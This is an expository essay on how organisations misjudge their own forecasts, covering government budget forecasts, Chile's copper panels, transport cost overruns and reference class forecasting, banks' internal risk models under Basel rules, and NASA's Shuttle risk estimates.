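Merola and Pérez compared EU governments' forecasts of their own budgets with those made by the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They found no clear difference between the governments' errors and the others', which is surprising because the Commission does not have to win national elections. All three tended to be too optimistic in election years, though the Commission and the OECD were less so. Governments were clearly more optimistic than the other two only when the economy was doing well.

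Merola and Pérez think outside forecasters pick up the government's bias when they rely on its information. A finance ministry knows things the Commission does not, such as how this month's tax receipts look and which spending plans are running late. The Commission would lose this information if it ignored the ministry, but listening to the ministry also means absorbing some of its political optimism. Because the Commission can't easily separate the information from the optimism, its forecast ends up close to the ministry's.

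The problem is worst when a euro country is likely to break the 3% deficit rule, which is when the Commission's forecast matters most. Gilbert and de Jong (2014), two economists at the Dutch central bank, examined the Commission's spring forecasts for 27 countries from 2001 to 2012 in *Does the Stability and Growth Pact induce a bias*. The Commission uses these forecasts to judge whether a country is breaking the rule. Gilbert and de Jong inferred governments' private expectations from earlier information, such as past deficits and the state of the economy. When a euro government probably expected to exceed 3%, the Commission's forecast was too optimistic by about 1.3% of GDP, even though the year in question had already begun. They found no clear bias for countries outside the euro, which could not be fined. The bias was smaller in euro countries that had an independent national forecaster,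 though the same doubt about cause and effect applies.

Merola and Pérez also work out how far a supervisor should use penalties to push a government towards a forecast based only on public information. In their model, the best weight on the public-information forecast is

weight = variance of the political bias ÷ (variance of the political bias + variance of the error from lacking inside information)

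Suppose political bias varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, and working without inside information adds an error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The variances are 4 and 1, so the public forecast should get a weight of 4/5. If the two standard deviations were swapped, it should get 1/5. The weight depends on how unpredictable the bias is, because the supervisor could subtract a constant bias.

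Merola and Pérez conclude that a national institution may be a better choice than an international one, because it is closer to the data. The United States has had one for decades, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which works for Congress and forecasts the same economy as the White House's budget office. Frankel and Schreger review research that found presidents' administrations were less accurate on growth, inflation and unemployment than the CBO or the Federal Reserve. The errors also differed by party, with Republican administrations forecasting too much inflation and Democratic ones too much unemployment.

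### What private forecasters missed too

Readers can also check a government's forecast against private forecasts, without waiting years for the outcome. Frankel and Schreger matched official forecasts with surveys of private forecasters from around the same date. The budget comparison covers up to 12 countries and the growth comparison up to 26. Positive numbers mean the forecast was too optimistic.

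| Forecast | Average official error | Average private error |
|---|---|---|
| Budget balance, one year ahead | 0.34% of GDP | 0.08% of GDP |
| Budget balance, two years ahead | 1.06% of GDP | 0.58% of GDP |
| Growth, one year ahead | 0.47 points | 0.30 points |
| Growth, two years ahead | 1.24 points | 1.11 points |

Governments were more optimistic than private forecasters in every row, and these gaps are statistically clear. The average errors are much less certain, because one global recession can dominate them.

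In two-year forecasts, the private forecasters' budget error was nearly 50% smaller than the governments', but their growth error was only about 10% smaller. A finance ministry that had used the private growth forecast would still have overestimated growth by more than a percentage point. The private forecasters failed to predict the 2008 crisis, even though they had no reason to hide it from their clients.

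Comparing official forecasts with private ones helps identify over-optimism. When a government's two-year budget forecast was one percentage point more optimistic than the private one, it tended to exceed the actual result by about one additional point. The pattern was weaker for one-year budget forecasts and could be due to chance. The comparison was better at identifying governments that were habitually optimistic than the years when a given government was unusually optimistic. Greece, for example, forecast faster growth than private forecasters did in 11 of 12 years.

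Britain went further and handed its official forecasts to an independent body, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), in 2010. Although the OBR has no election to win, for years it overestimated how quickly productivity, the amount workers produce per hour, would recover from the financial crisis. In November 2025 it cut its forecast for medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% a year to 1%. Its repeated misses in one direction look like sincere optimism, since it has no obvious stake in the answer, and making a forecaster independent does not remove that kind of bias.

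### Chile's expert panels

Chile is the world's biggest copper exporter, and its government collects a lot more money when the copper price rises. Governments are tempted to treat the high price as permanent. Since the early 2000s, Chile has therefore had a rule that ties spending to the revenue the government would collect in normal times. It leaves much of the decision about what counts as normal to two panels of outside experts.

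Frankel (2011), in *A Solution to Fiscal Procyclicality*, reports that the copper panel's members come from mining companies, the financial sector, research centres and universities. Plusmining's *2026 Budget*, by a mining consultancy, sets out the timetable for a recent round:

1. Experts who want to take part register by the end of June.
2. The finance ministry and its budget office choose the members and announce them in mid-July.
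3. The ministry gives the panels their methodological inputs a week later, and the members have until mid-August to send in their projections. One panel estimates how much the economy can produce when it is neither booming nor in recession. The other estimates the long-term price of copper, which in practice means the next ten years.
4. The ministry publishes the results at the end of August.
5. The ministry uses them to calculate the government's normal revenue, and from that how much it may spend without missing its budget target.

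If copper sells for $4 a pound and the panel puts the long-term price at $3, the government has to save the revenue from the extra dollar. If the price falls to $2, the government can borrow or use its savings to cover the gap.

During the boom of 2003 to 2008, many Chileans wanted the government to spend the extra copper revenue. By 2008 copper cost more than four times as much as in 2001, but the panel judged that most of the increase was temporary. The government ran a surplus that reached almost 9% of GDP and put about 12% of GDP into a national savings fund. President Michelle Bachelet's approval rating was low in June 2008. When the global recession arrived and the copper price fell, the government spent heavily from its savings, and by mid-2009 her rating was the highest of any president since Chile's return to democracy.

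Frankel gives much of the credit to the panels and points out that Chile's official forecasts, unlike most countries', were not too optimistic. That is weaker evidence for the panels than it looks, because private forecasters were not too optimistic either. In the later data from Frankel and Schreger, the government underestimated Chile's budget balance by 0.86% of GDP on average, and private forecasters underestimated it by 0.94%. The government may have been lucky that its forecasts covered a long copper boom. Its growth forecasts in the same data were a little too high. The better argument for the panels is that they made it hard for a government to spend a windfall, whoever had forecast it.

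The ministry still chooses the panels' members, gives them their methods and sets the budget target. Its budget office also forecasts the next year's tax revenue, and Chile's recent errors have been in these forecasts.

In 2024 Chile aimed for a deficit of 1.9% of GDP, adjusted for the state of the economy and the copper price. The final figure was 3.3%, according to USS's *Claves del Informe de Finanzas Públicas Primer Trimestre de 2025* (2025), a briefing from a Chilean university. Revenue was about $4.3 billion below the forecast, according to Consejo Fiscal Autónomo's *Informe sobre desviaciones de las metas de Balance Estructural* (2025). Taxpayers outside mining paid $4.5 billion less than expected, and lithium brought in $1.2 billion less. Large private copper mines, pension contributions and some smaller sources made up part of the difference. The government collected only 15.6% of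 the revenue it had expected from capital brought back into the country under a new tax compliance law. It cut spending by $800 million, but would have had to cut another $4.3 billion to meet its target.

The panels could not have prevented this, because they do not forecast next year's income tax. Chile also has an independent fiscal council, created in 2019, that reviews the ministry's economic assumptions and the budget office's projections (Consejo Fiscal Autónomo, 2026). The council warned early in 2024 that the government might miss its target, and it repeated the warning twice. Tax revenue had grown 1.3% in the year to August, and by October the council had calculated that it would have to grow 30.5% in the last four months of the year to reach the forecast (Consejo Fiscal Autónomo, 2024). In the previous decade, revenue had grown that fast at the end of a year only in 2021, during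 the recovery from the pandemic.

The council also found that governments missed their original targets under the budget rule in 13 of the 23 years from 2001 to 2023. They missed their revised targets in only eight of those years. The council says governments often changed a target when they saw they would have trouble meeting it.

After the 2024 miss, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) sent a technical mission, which warned about the revenue estimates in March 2025. The fiscal council also questioned them. Late that year, tax revenue again differed from what the government expected, and according to El Mercurio (2026) the government said it was surprised.

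## How far do project promoters miss their own costs and dates?

A railway's promoter has more control over the result than a finance ministry, which can blame a missed revenue forecast on the economy. Once the trains are running, anyone with access to the accounts can compare the final cost with the estimate that persuaded the government to build the railway.

Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the actual construction costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries with the estimates available at the time of the decision to build, adjusting for inflation. The projects opened between 1927 and 1998 and cost about $90 billion altogether.

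| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% | 38 points |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | 62 points |
| Roads | 167 | 20% | 30 points |
| All | 258 | 28% | 39 points |

Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects. Rail overruns averaged 34% in Europe, 41% in North America and 65% in a group of ten developing countries and Japan. Overruns vary widely, particularly for bridges and tunnels, so an average is a poor guide to any single project.

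### Were the promoters lying?

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors thought that many of the low estimates were deliberate. Honest errors should fall on both sides of the true cost, and they should shrink as engineers gain experience and methods improve. But overruns were about as large at the end of the 70-year period as at the start. Optimism might explain a beginner's low estimate, they argued, but a whole profession would have noticed its mistake after a few decades. A promoter whose low estimate wins approval gets to build the project and is rarely penalized when the cost rises.

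They also cited interviews that Martin Wachs, an American planning researcher, had conducted with officials, consultants and planners who worked on US transit projects. Many told him that they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's cost estimate and raised its passenger forecast for a local politician who wanted it built. Wachs's sample was small, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledged that they had not conclusively proved that lying was the main cause.

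Even if cities estimate honestly, selection could produce much the same pattern when they compete for a grant and low estimates tend to win, as it did with the ten road firms. Experience would not necessarily fix this, because each new competition favours whoever guessed too low. Engineers can also underestimate by adding up the most likely cost of each item and leaving out the trouble that nearly every project runs into somewhere. The World Bank called this the "Everything Goes According to Plan" principle. In its 1987 prospectus, Eurotunnel suggested 10% as a reasonable allowance for surprises in building the Channel Tunnel, but the project overran by 80%.

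Flyvbjerg later gave optimism a larger role. In *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018) treat optimism as the better explanation where political pressure is weak and strategic misrepresentation as the better explanation where that pressure is strong.

### What the critics dispute

Critics of these comparisons say the estimate made at the decision to build comes too early to be a fair baseline. By the time a contractor signs, the engineers have a detailed design and real prices, and an overrun measured from that point would usually be smaller. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors reply that legislators decide using the early estimate, so its accuracy is what matters to them. The early estimate seems right for judging promoters, though the later one is a fairer test of the engineers.

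Projects also change after their costs are estimated. The Los Angeles Blue Line, a light railway, gained safer crossings, better sidewalks and new fences along the way. These additions raised the cost but improved the railway, so critics say that comparing the estimate with the final cost compares two different projects. The researchers answer that promoters often leave out safety and environmental work that they will have to do anyway, then add it gradually after approval. This is a good answer for fences at a crossing but would be a poor one for an extra station that residents asked for later, and the average overruns don't separate these two kinds of addition.

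The sample is the weakest part of the study. The researchers considered all 343 projects for which they could get data, then dropped 85 because the data were unreliable, too old or incomplete. They believe the sample understates cost overruns, since managers of badly run projects have a reason to hide their accounts. As evidence, they point out that road projects examined by Sweden's national auditor had larger overruns than the other roads. But auditors may be drawn to projects in trouble, in which case the Swedish figures suggest that the sample overstates overruns.

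The argument became heated. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) cites a 2019 reply by Flyvbjerg and 12 co-authors titled *On De-bunking 'Fake News' in the Post-Truth Era*.

Even allowing for these objections, projects still overrun on average. In *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*, Britain's Department for Transport now expects costs to exceed the estimate at final approval by an average of 20% for roads and 30% for rail. Its figures come from a study by Oxford Global Projects that used data on 2,522 projects. Flyvbjerg has chaired that consultancy, so the figures aren't an independent check on his earlier work.

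### Reference class forecasting

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed correcting for planners' optimism by ignoring the details of the project and looking at how similar ones turned out. Kahneman had once been on a team writing a school curriculum. When someone asked the team's expert how long comparable groups had taken, he gave a far longer time than he had just forecast for his own group. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

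*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) explains how Britain turned this idea into a procedure for transport. For a new road, it works like this:

1. **Choose the class.** Planners collect finished projects with a similar risk of overrun. Twenty or thirty are enough to start with, and the British road class had 172.
2. **Plot the overruns.** They sort the projects from the smallest overrun to the largest and draw a curve of how many stayed within each level. Of the roads, 40% overran by no more than 10%, and 80% by no more than 32%.
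3. **Pick an acceptable chance of overrun.** A city with no money beyond the approved budget might accept a 20% chance, or only 10%.
4. **Read off the uplift.** This is the percentage to add to the estimate. For a 20% chance of overrun, the curve gives 32%, so a £100 million road becomes a £132 million road. For a 50% chance the uplift is 15%, and for a 10% chance it is 45%.

The equivalent uplifts for rail, based on 46 projects, were 40% for a 50% chance of overrun, 57% for a 20% chance and 68% for a 10% chance.

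The Department for Transport now uses the average rather than the 50% figure, which is the midpoint. A few projects overrun enormously and pull the average above the midpoint, so a government that budgeted every road at the midpoint would run short. The original advice, that an investor with many projects could use the 50% figure because savings on some would pay for overruns on others, was therefore slightly too optimistic.

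### Edinburgh's tram

Edinburgh was the first place to use these uplifts. In 2004, TIE, the city-owned company promoting the tram, estimated a base cost of £255 million for one planned line and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Arup, which was reviewing the plan on behalf of the Scottish Parliament, applied the rail uplifts to the base cost instead. It got £357 million for a 50% chance of overrun and £400 million for a 20% chance.

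The planners later redrew the scheme. In December 2007 the city council approved a line from the airport to Newhaven, on the coast. TIE expected it to open in early 2011. The table compares TIE's figures with those the rail uplifts would have given.

| | Cost |
|---|---|
| TIE's base estimate | £449 million |
| TIE's estimate with its risk allowance | £498 million |
| Funding available | £545 million |
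| Base plus 40% (50% chance of overrun) | £629 million |
| Base plus 57% (20% chance) | £705 million |
| Base plus 68% (10% chance) | £754 million |
| Actual cost of a shorter line | £776 million |

TIE believed it had only a 10% chance of exceeding its £498 million estimate. Even the lowest uplifted figure was £84 million more than the available funding, though the comparison is rough because the uplifts leave out the extra inflation that a delay brings. The Edinburgh tram opened in May 2014, three years late, and ran only as far as York Place in the city centre. A public inquiry later put the full cost at £835.7 million, including borrowing, compensation and outstanding claims, according to The Independent.

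Arup had shown TIE's optimism in 2004, yet the final business case contained no uplift. Flyvbjerg and Budzier traced how it disappeared. In 2005 TIE classified the tram as standard civil engineering, a category whose data came from three road projects. This let TIE start from an uplift of 44% instead of the 66% for the category that normally covered light rail. TIE then cut the 44% to 24%, citing its progress in managing 237 risks.

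In 2006 TIE dropped the uplift, arguing that its cautious risk allowance was larger than the one the official guidance required. Flyvbjerg and Budzier checked this using the December 2007 figures, which also covered a planned second phase. TIE's allowance was £51.6 million, but the guidance would have required £72.6 million. Transport Scotland, the national transport agency, had called the allowance optimistic, and TIE answered that its contracting strategy had changed the risks.

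Flyvbjerg and Budzier did not accuse TIE of lying, and judged its approach fairly typical of such projects at the time. They blamed the usual method of having experts list what could go wrong and guess the probabilities, which can make an optimistic estimate look precise. The Herald reported that the inquiry did criticise TIE for failing to follow the guidance. TIE had a plausible reason for every reduction, but it also wanted to build the tram.

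### Britain's compulsory uplifts

Since 2003, the UK Treasury has told public bodies to correct for optimism. Its *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* provides starting figures, based on a study of 50 large public projects, for bodies that lack their own data.

| Type of project | Added to cost | Added to construction time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 4% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 20% |
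| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 25% |
| Equipment and development, including software | 200% | 54% |

Promoters can reduce these uplifts by showing that they have dealt with the causes of past overruns. By the time they sign a contract, the cost uplift may be as low as 2% for a standard building or 10% for equipment and development. Promoters can easily abuse this, as the Edinburgh case shows.

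HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) keeps the adjustment compulsory but recommends that each public body base it on its own average forecast errors or those of similar bodies, with the generic figures as a fallback. The Department for Transport's uplifts shrink as a plan matures. The uplift for rail projects is 56% at the first outline, 33% at the next stage and 30% at final approval, while for IT projects it is 69%, 50% and 42%.

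Later projects may have come closer to their estimates, though the evidence is mixed. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports that, with the uplifts and contingencies in use at the time, estimates rose by only 7% on average as rail projects advanced. But the department's rail research drew on Network Rail projects, about 90% of which cost less than £7 million, so it is weak evidence about a new metro. Crossrail, London's new east–west railway, had a reference class forecast and a budget of about £16 billion. It cost nearly £19 billion and opened in 2022, more than three years late. Edinburgh did better when it finally extended its tram to Newhaven. The business case included £50 million to allow for optimism, and British Trams Online, in *Edinburgh Trams Inquiry report finally released*, noted no big overruns or major delays.

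Researchers have also tested the method on past projects. The department cites a study of 420 buildings in Turkey in which the method made cost forecasts more accurate, and another of 56 projects in which it outperformed two standard techniques. These tests show that the method can predict costs, but they can't show how managers will behave once they have the larger budget.

### Does the extra money get spent?

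A manager given £132 million for a £100 million road has little reason to finish it for £100 million, and contractors who know about the extra money may raise their bids. Some forecasters told Wachs that they kept estimates low to save public money. The economist Leonard Merewitz concluded in 1973 that "keeping costs low is more important than estimating costs correctly".

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors reply that false estimates waste more than they save, because governments end up building the wrong things. Both sides have a point, and the British government tries to satisfy both by separating the decision to build from the budget. The Department for Transport requires its uplifts only when it compares a project's costs with its benefits. The Treasury says the organisation should normally hold the reserve for remaining risks itself rather than give it to the project. The government can therefore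 judge the road as though it will cost £132 million, while the manager works to a smaller budget and has to ask for any more.

This arrangement has drawbacks. A 2013 review that the department cites found that managers pad their estimates when reserves are hard to get. It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement in accuracy is real, because a project that spends its whole allowance looks perfectly forecast.

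Uplifts can also be unfair to careful planners because they add the same percentage to careful and careless estimates. In 2017 the actuaries' professional body told Britain's infrastructure commission that such large allowances distort comparisons between projects, according to TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017).

### Tesla's self-driving dates

Tesla has sold a "Full Self-Driving" package since 2016, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, forecast nearly every year from 2015 to 2025 that full autonomy was a year or two away. The early dates helped sell the package, but we can't tell from that whether Musk believed them.

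| Date of forecast | What Musk expected | What existed at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Driver assistance that needed constant attention |
| October 2016 | A hands-free drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | No robotaxis |
| July 2020 | The basic functions of a car that can drive itself anywhere, in 2020 | A test version for a few customers, who had to supervise it |
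| January 2021 | Cars that drive more reliably than people, in 2021 | A larger supervised test |
| January 2022 | Self-driving safer than a human, in 2022 | Supervised software for North American buyers |
| April 2023 | Full autonomy in 2023 | Supervised software |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California in 2025 | Robotaxis in Austin, generally with a Tesla employee on board |
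| July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Services in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area |

By November 2026, Tesla was running robotaxis without a supervisor in five Texas cities and three in Florida, and they had driven more than 3.3 million miles. Its Bay Area cars still carried a supervisor, and owners of ordinary Teslas still had to watch the road.

The Treasury's 54% time uplift for equipment and development would have extended Musk's original estimate from two years to about three, or early 2019. That is far too early, because the uplift comes from projects whose builders broadly knew how to finish them, and nobody in 2015 knew what it would take to finish a self-driving car. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) acknowledges that a good reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technology.

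Musk's own record is not clearly a better reference class, because its nine misses all concern one engineering problem and so are far from independent. Seven of his forecasts had already failed by October 2024, which gave readers good reason to doubt the one he made that month. Yet the Texas part of that forecast came true within a year of its deadline.

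## What happens when an organisation measures its own risk?

A forecast of risk is harder to check than a forecast of a railway's cost, which can be compared with the final accounts. Yet since 2007, international banking rules have let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans and have tied the banks' obligations to those estimates.

Banks must have enough capital, the part of their funding that comes from shareholders. When borrowers default, the losses reduce this capital before they affect depositors. Regulators set a minimum because shareholders would often rather put in less. Shareholders earn a higher return on a smaller stake, and deposit insurance and bailouts leave other people to cover part of the losses if the bank collapses.

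The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed its first rules in 1988. A bank needed €8 million of capital for a €100 million loan to almost any company, regardless of how risky the company was. Risky borrowers pay more interest, so banks had a reason to prefer them. The 2007 rules, known as Basel II, were meant to fix this. A bank with approved models could estimate each company's probability of defaulting within a year, and a formula turned the estimate into a capital requirement. For an unsecured €100 million loan, the bank needs about €5.2 million at a probability of 0.38% and €5.85 million at 0.49%. The formula is steepest for the safest companies, so a small cut to a low estimate saves more capital than the same cut to a high one.

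### German loans under two sets of rules

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used the slow introduction of these rules in Germany. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, the 45 that adopted the models held about half of the loans. Supervisors had to approve the model for each group of loans before the bank could use it to set capital, and the whole process could take five years. In the meantime, each of these banks estimated default probabilities for two sets of company loans, but only one set of estimates affected its capital.

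| Loans at the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate did not affect capital | Estimate set the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Companies that defaulted, by year | 1.9% to 2.6% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

Estimates used to set capital were too low in all five years, while the others were about right in 2008 and slightly too high after that. The German economy both shrank and recovered during the period, so an unexpected recession can't explain the difference.

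Many companies borrowed from two of these banks, and sometimes only one had switched that group of loans to the new rules. Behn and colleagues found that, for the same company in the same year, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower at the bank that had switched, where it affected how much capital the bank had to hold. They calculated that if the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76% more than they had to hold under the rules.

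The banks underestimated defaults by the largest factor on the loans where a low estimate saved them the most. Among the quarter of loans they rated safest, they expected 0.06% of borrowers to default within a year, but 0.53% did, about nine times the estimate. Among the quarter they rated riskiest, defaults were only about 1.2 times the estimate. Banks with less capital also gave the same company a lower probability of default than banks with more capital did.

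It is less clear that anyone lied. The higher interest rates suggest that the banks knew these loans were risky, though Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates from company accounts and could do so for only a small part of the sample. Estimates for existing loans barely changed when a group of loans switched to the new rules, so the banks do not seem to have simply lowered their numbers. The problem was mainly with new loans. By 2009, the gap between defaults and estimates was about 0.8 percentage points wider for loans from the first year of the new rules than for loans from the year before.

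Selection could cause this even if every bank built its model honestly. The bank whose model rates a company as least risky needs the least capital for the loan, so it can offer the best terms and tends to win the business, much as the lowest of ten honest bidders wins the road contract. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened but consider it a smaller factor. Selection doesn't obviously explain why banks short of capital were more optimistic. Whatever the cause, banks with models increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks without them, and held less capital against their loans than regulators had intended.

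### Different banks, the same borrower

A supervisor who can't tell whether a bank's 0.4% risk estimate for a company is right can still compare it with estimates from the company's other lenders. American regulators collect the estimates that banks make for large loans they share. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared those estimates loan by loan and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk.

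Their earlier version, *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), covers 15 banks and almost 15,000 loans between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median for the same loan, while another's averaged 69% above it. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimated default probabilities were about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap in estimates between low-capital and high-capital banks reached about one percentage point, which could change the capital needed for a typical loan by a third.

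The pattern also appeared within individual banks. When a bank's capital ratio fell, its risk estimates fell relative to other banks' estimates, so the pattern probably isn't just a result of bolder banks holding less capital and worrying less about defaults. It was weaker for borrowers listed on a stock exchange, about which outsiders know more. Estimates from banks with less capital also explained the interest rates they charged less well, which may mean that their lending staff had information that was missing from the regulatory report.

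A comparison with the median can't show which banks were right, and like the comparison among American pension funds, it would miss an error that all 15 banks shared. Some of the 15 were also still on a trial run, so their estimates did not yet set their capital. Nine American banks in a Federal Reserve study disagreed widely about default probabilities, but only a few were consistently on one side of the median. The American evidence suggests a problem at particular banks more than a habit of the whole industry.

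### Backtesting

Banks also use models to measure the risk of the shares, bonds and currencies they trade. Each day a bank reports a loss that it expects to exceed on only one day in 100, and its capital requirement depends on that figure. Suppose a bank reported $100 million. Under the rules in the period that researchers have studied, it scaled this up to a ten-day loss of about $316 million and multiplied the result by at least 3, which gave a minimum capital requirement of about $950 million. Reporting $80 million instead would have lowered that minimum by about $190 million.

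This forecast can be tested every day, unlike a forecast of the next decade's investment returns. In backtesting, the supervisor counts breaches, the days on which the bank lost more than its limit. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 breaches in a year of about 250 trading days. Too many breaches raise the multiplier. The chances in the table assume that losses on different days are independent.

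| Breaches in a year | Multiplier | Chance if losses exceed the limit on 1% of days, as reported | Chance if they exceed it on 2% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 89% | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | 3.40 to 3.85 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | under 0.1% | 3% |

The test is fairly lenient. A bank that breaches its limit twice as often as it should has a 44% chance of avoiding any penalty in a given year. A stricter test would penalise more banks that had simply been unlucky.

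*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) covers the limits and breaches of 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. Breaches are useful to count because their frequency should not depend on how much risk a bank takes. A bank that takes more risk but has an accurate model reports a higher limit and still breaches it on one day in 100.

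The banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter, close to the 0.63 that an accurate model would produce. But when a bank's equity, its shareholders' stake, was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, the bank went on to have 1.17 more breaches. Begley and colleagues estimate that this corresponds to under-reporting risk by about 20%. They compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter, so neither a permanently poor model nor a general market panic explains the result.

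A bank might still have been both short of capital and badly surprised by the financial crisis. To separate these explanations, Begley and colleagues looked at the fifth breach in a year, which brings closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier. A bank with few recent breaches has good reason to avoid reaching five, while one almost certain to get there has less to lose. Banks with four to eight breaches over the previous three quarters averaged 2.38 breaches in the next quarter, against 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. This fits the incentive, but a bad model would also keep producing breaches. The gap remained when they compared only banks near the boundary, though just 24 observations fell above it.

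The long-run average of 0.54 also doesn't show when the models failed. Between 2002 and 2006 the banks averaged only 0.09 breaches a quarter. The models looked too cautious, and a supervisor who checked them in 2006 would have found almost nothing wrong. The average rose to 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, then fell to 0.15. UBS had 25 breaches in a single quarter.

The penalty is also rather weak. If daily losses follow a bell curve, a bank that reports a limit 20% too low will exceed it on about 3% of days, or eight times a year. Begley and colleagues give the multiplier for eight breaches as 3.75. Since 3.75 times 80 equals 3 times 100, the bank then needs as much capital as if it had told the truth. The higher multiplier ends the saving but does not recover what the bank saved earlier. This might appeal to a bank that is desperate for capital today and expects to find it more easily next year.

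Backtesting is even harder for company loans, because safe companies rarely default. Suppose a supervisor checks one model on 200 of the companies that German banks rated safest. The model estimates that 0.06% of such companies will default within a year, but the true rate is 0.53%. There is about a 35% chance that none of the 200 will default that year, and the supervisor will then see no sign that the estimate is about nine times too low. Behn and colleagues could see the error because they had data on hundreds of thousands of loans from many banks, whereas supervisors checked the models one at a time.

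### A floor under the models

The Basel Committee's later remedy, the output floor, works without anyone having to prove that a model is wrong. The bank calculates its capital requirement twice, once with its own models and once with the regulators' standard formula. Once the floor is fully in force, the requirement can't be less than 72.5% of the formula's result. If the formula gives €8 billion and the models give €4.5 billion, the bank needs €5.8 billion.

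The German loans offer a rough check on the 72.5% figure. For the loans the banks rated safest, their estimates implied €1.9 million of capital per €100 million of unsecured lending. Actual defaults would have implied €6.1 million, and a floor at 72.5% of the old flat €8 million would have required €5.8 million. The real floor applies to a bank's total requirement, not to each group of loans, so a bank can still offset low estimates on some loans with high ones on others.

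By the end of September 2025 the floor was in effect in around 80% of the Basel Committee's 27 member jurisdictions (Basel Committee, 2025). The European Union has generally applied its version of the rules since January 2025 (A&O Shearman, *Prudential regulation in 2026*), but it is raising the floor gradually, to 55% in 2026. Britain will start in January 2027 and reach the full 72.5% in 2030 (KPMG, *Basel 3.1*). The United States abandoned its 2023 plan for the new rules in March 2026 and proposed another (R Street Institute, 2026). The Federal Reserve was still preparing the final version at the start of December (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*). Large American banks already face a stricter legal limit, since they must meet the standard formula's requirement in full whatever their own models estimate.

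Banks object that the floor makes the rules less sensitive to risk. A standard formula has little information to distinguish companies, particularly in Germany, where only 0.1% of the companies in the study had an outside credit rating. Once a bank is at the floor, switching to safer borrowers may not reduce its requirement at all, while lending to riskier ones earns more interest. The 1988 rules had the same problem. The objection could apply to many banks, since *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* reports an older projection that the floor would determine the requirements of almost a quarter of them by 2028.

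The banks are right that a bank whose loans really are very safe will need more capital than it should. But the floor mainly affects banks that report unusually little risk, and in Germany the lowest estimates were the least accurate. The models still matter for any bank above the floor. The drawback seems acceptable for a rule that works even when supervisors can't find the error. A similar floor for AI risk would first need a standard formula.

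### The Space Shuttle

NASA had far less data about its Space Shuttle than a bank has about its borrowers. In January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke apart on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who was on the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the Shuttle and its crew. In his appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), he wrote that the answers ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher figures and managers the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that if the risk were 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

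He found similar disagreement about the main engines. Engineers at the company that built them put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. NASA's engineers put it at 1 in 300, and their managers put it at 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

The officer responsible for safety around the launch site had used a reference class of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121, or about 1 in 25, had failed. Allowing for early mistakes and for extra care with parts and inspections, he thought a failure rate slightly below 1 in 100 might be possible for each of the Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. NASA officials answered that the Shuttle carried people, so "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Their answer confused how safe a crewed vehicle ought to be with how safe it is.

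Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure, without claiming to know which was right. The managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success so that it would keep funding the agency, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean they were barely communicating with their own engineers.

The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011. NASA lost Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, or about 1 loss in 68 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, there would have been a 39% chance of losing at least two Shuttles. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been about one in a million. Two losses are too few to give a precise rate. Anything from about 0.2% to 5% per flight is plausible, but the managers' figure, 0.001%, is far below that range.

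### What 24 safe flights proved

Before Challenger, the managers could point to 24 flights without a loss, but this record proved very little. If each flight has the same probability *p* of a loss, the chance of *n* safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a loss rate of 11.7%, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen 5% of the time. So the record ruled out, at 95% confidence, only loss rates above about 12%. For long runs, dividing 3 by the number of flights gives nearly the same upper limit.

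| Flights without a loss | Highest loss rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7%, or about 1 in 9 |
| 100 | 3.0%, or about 1 in 34 |
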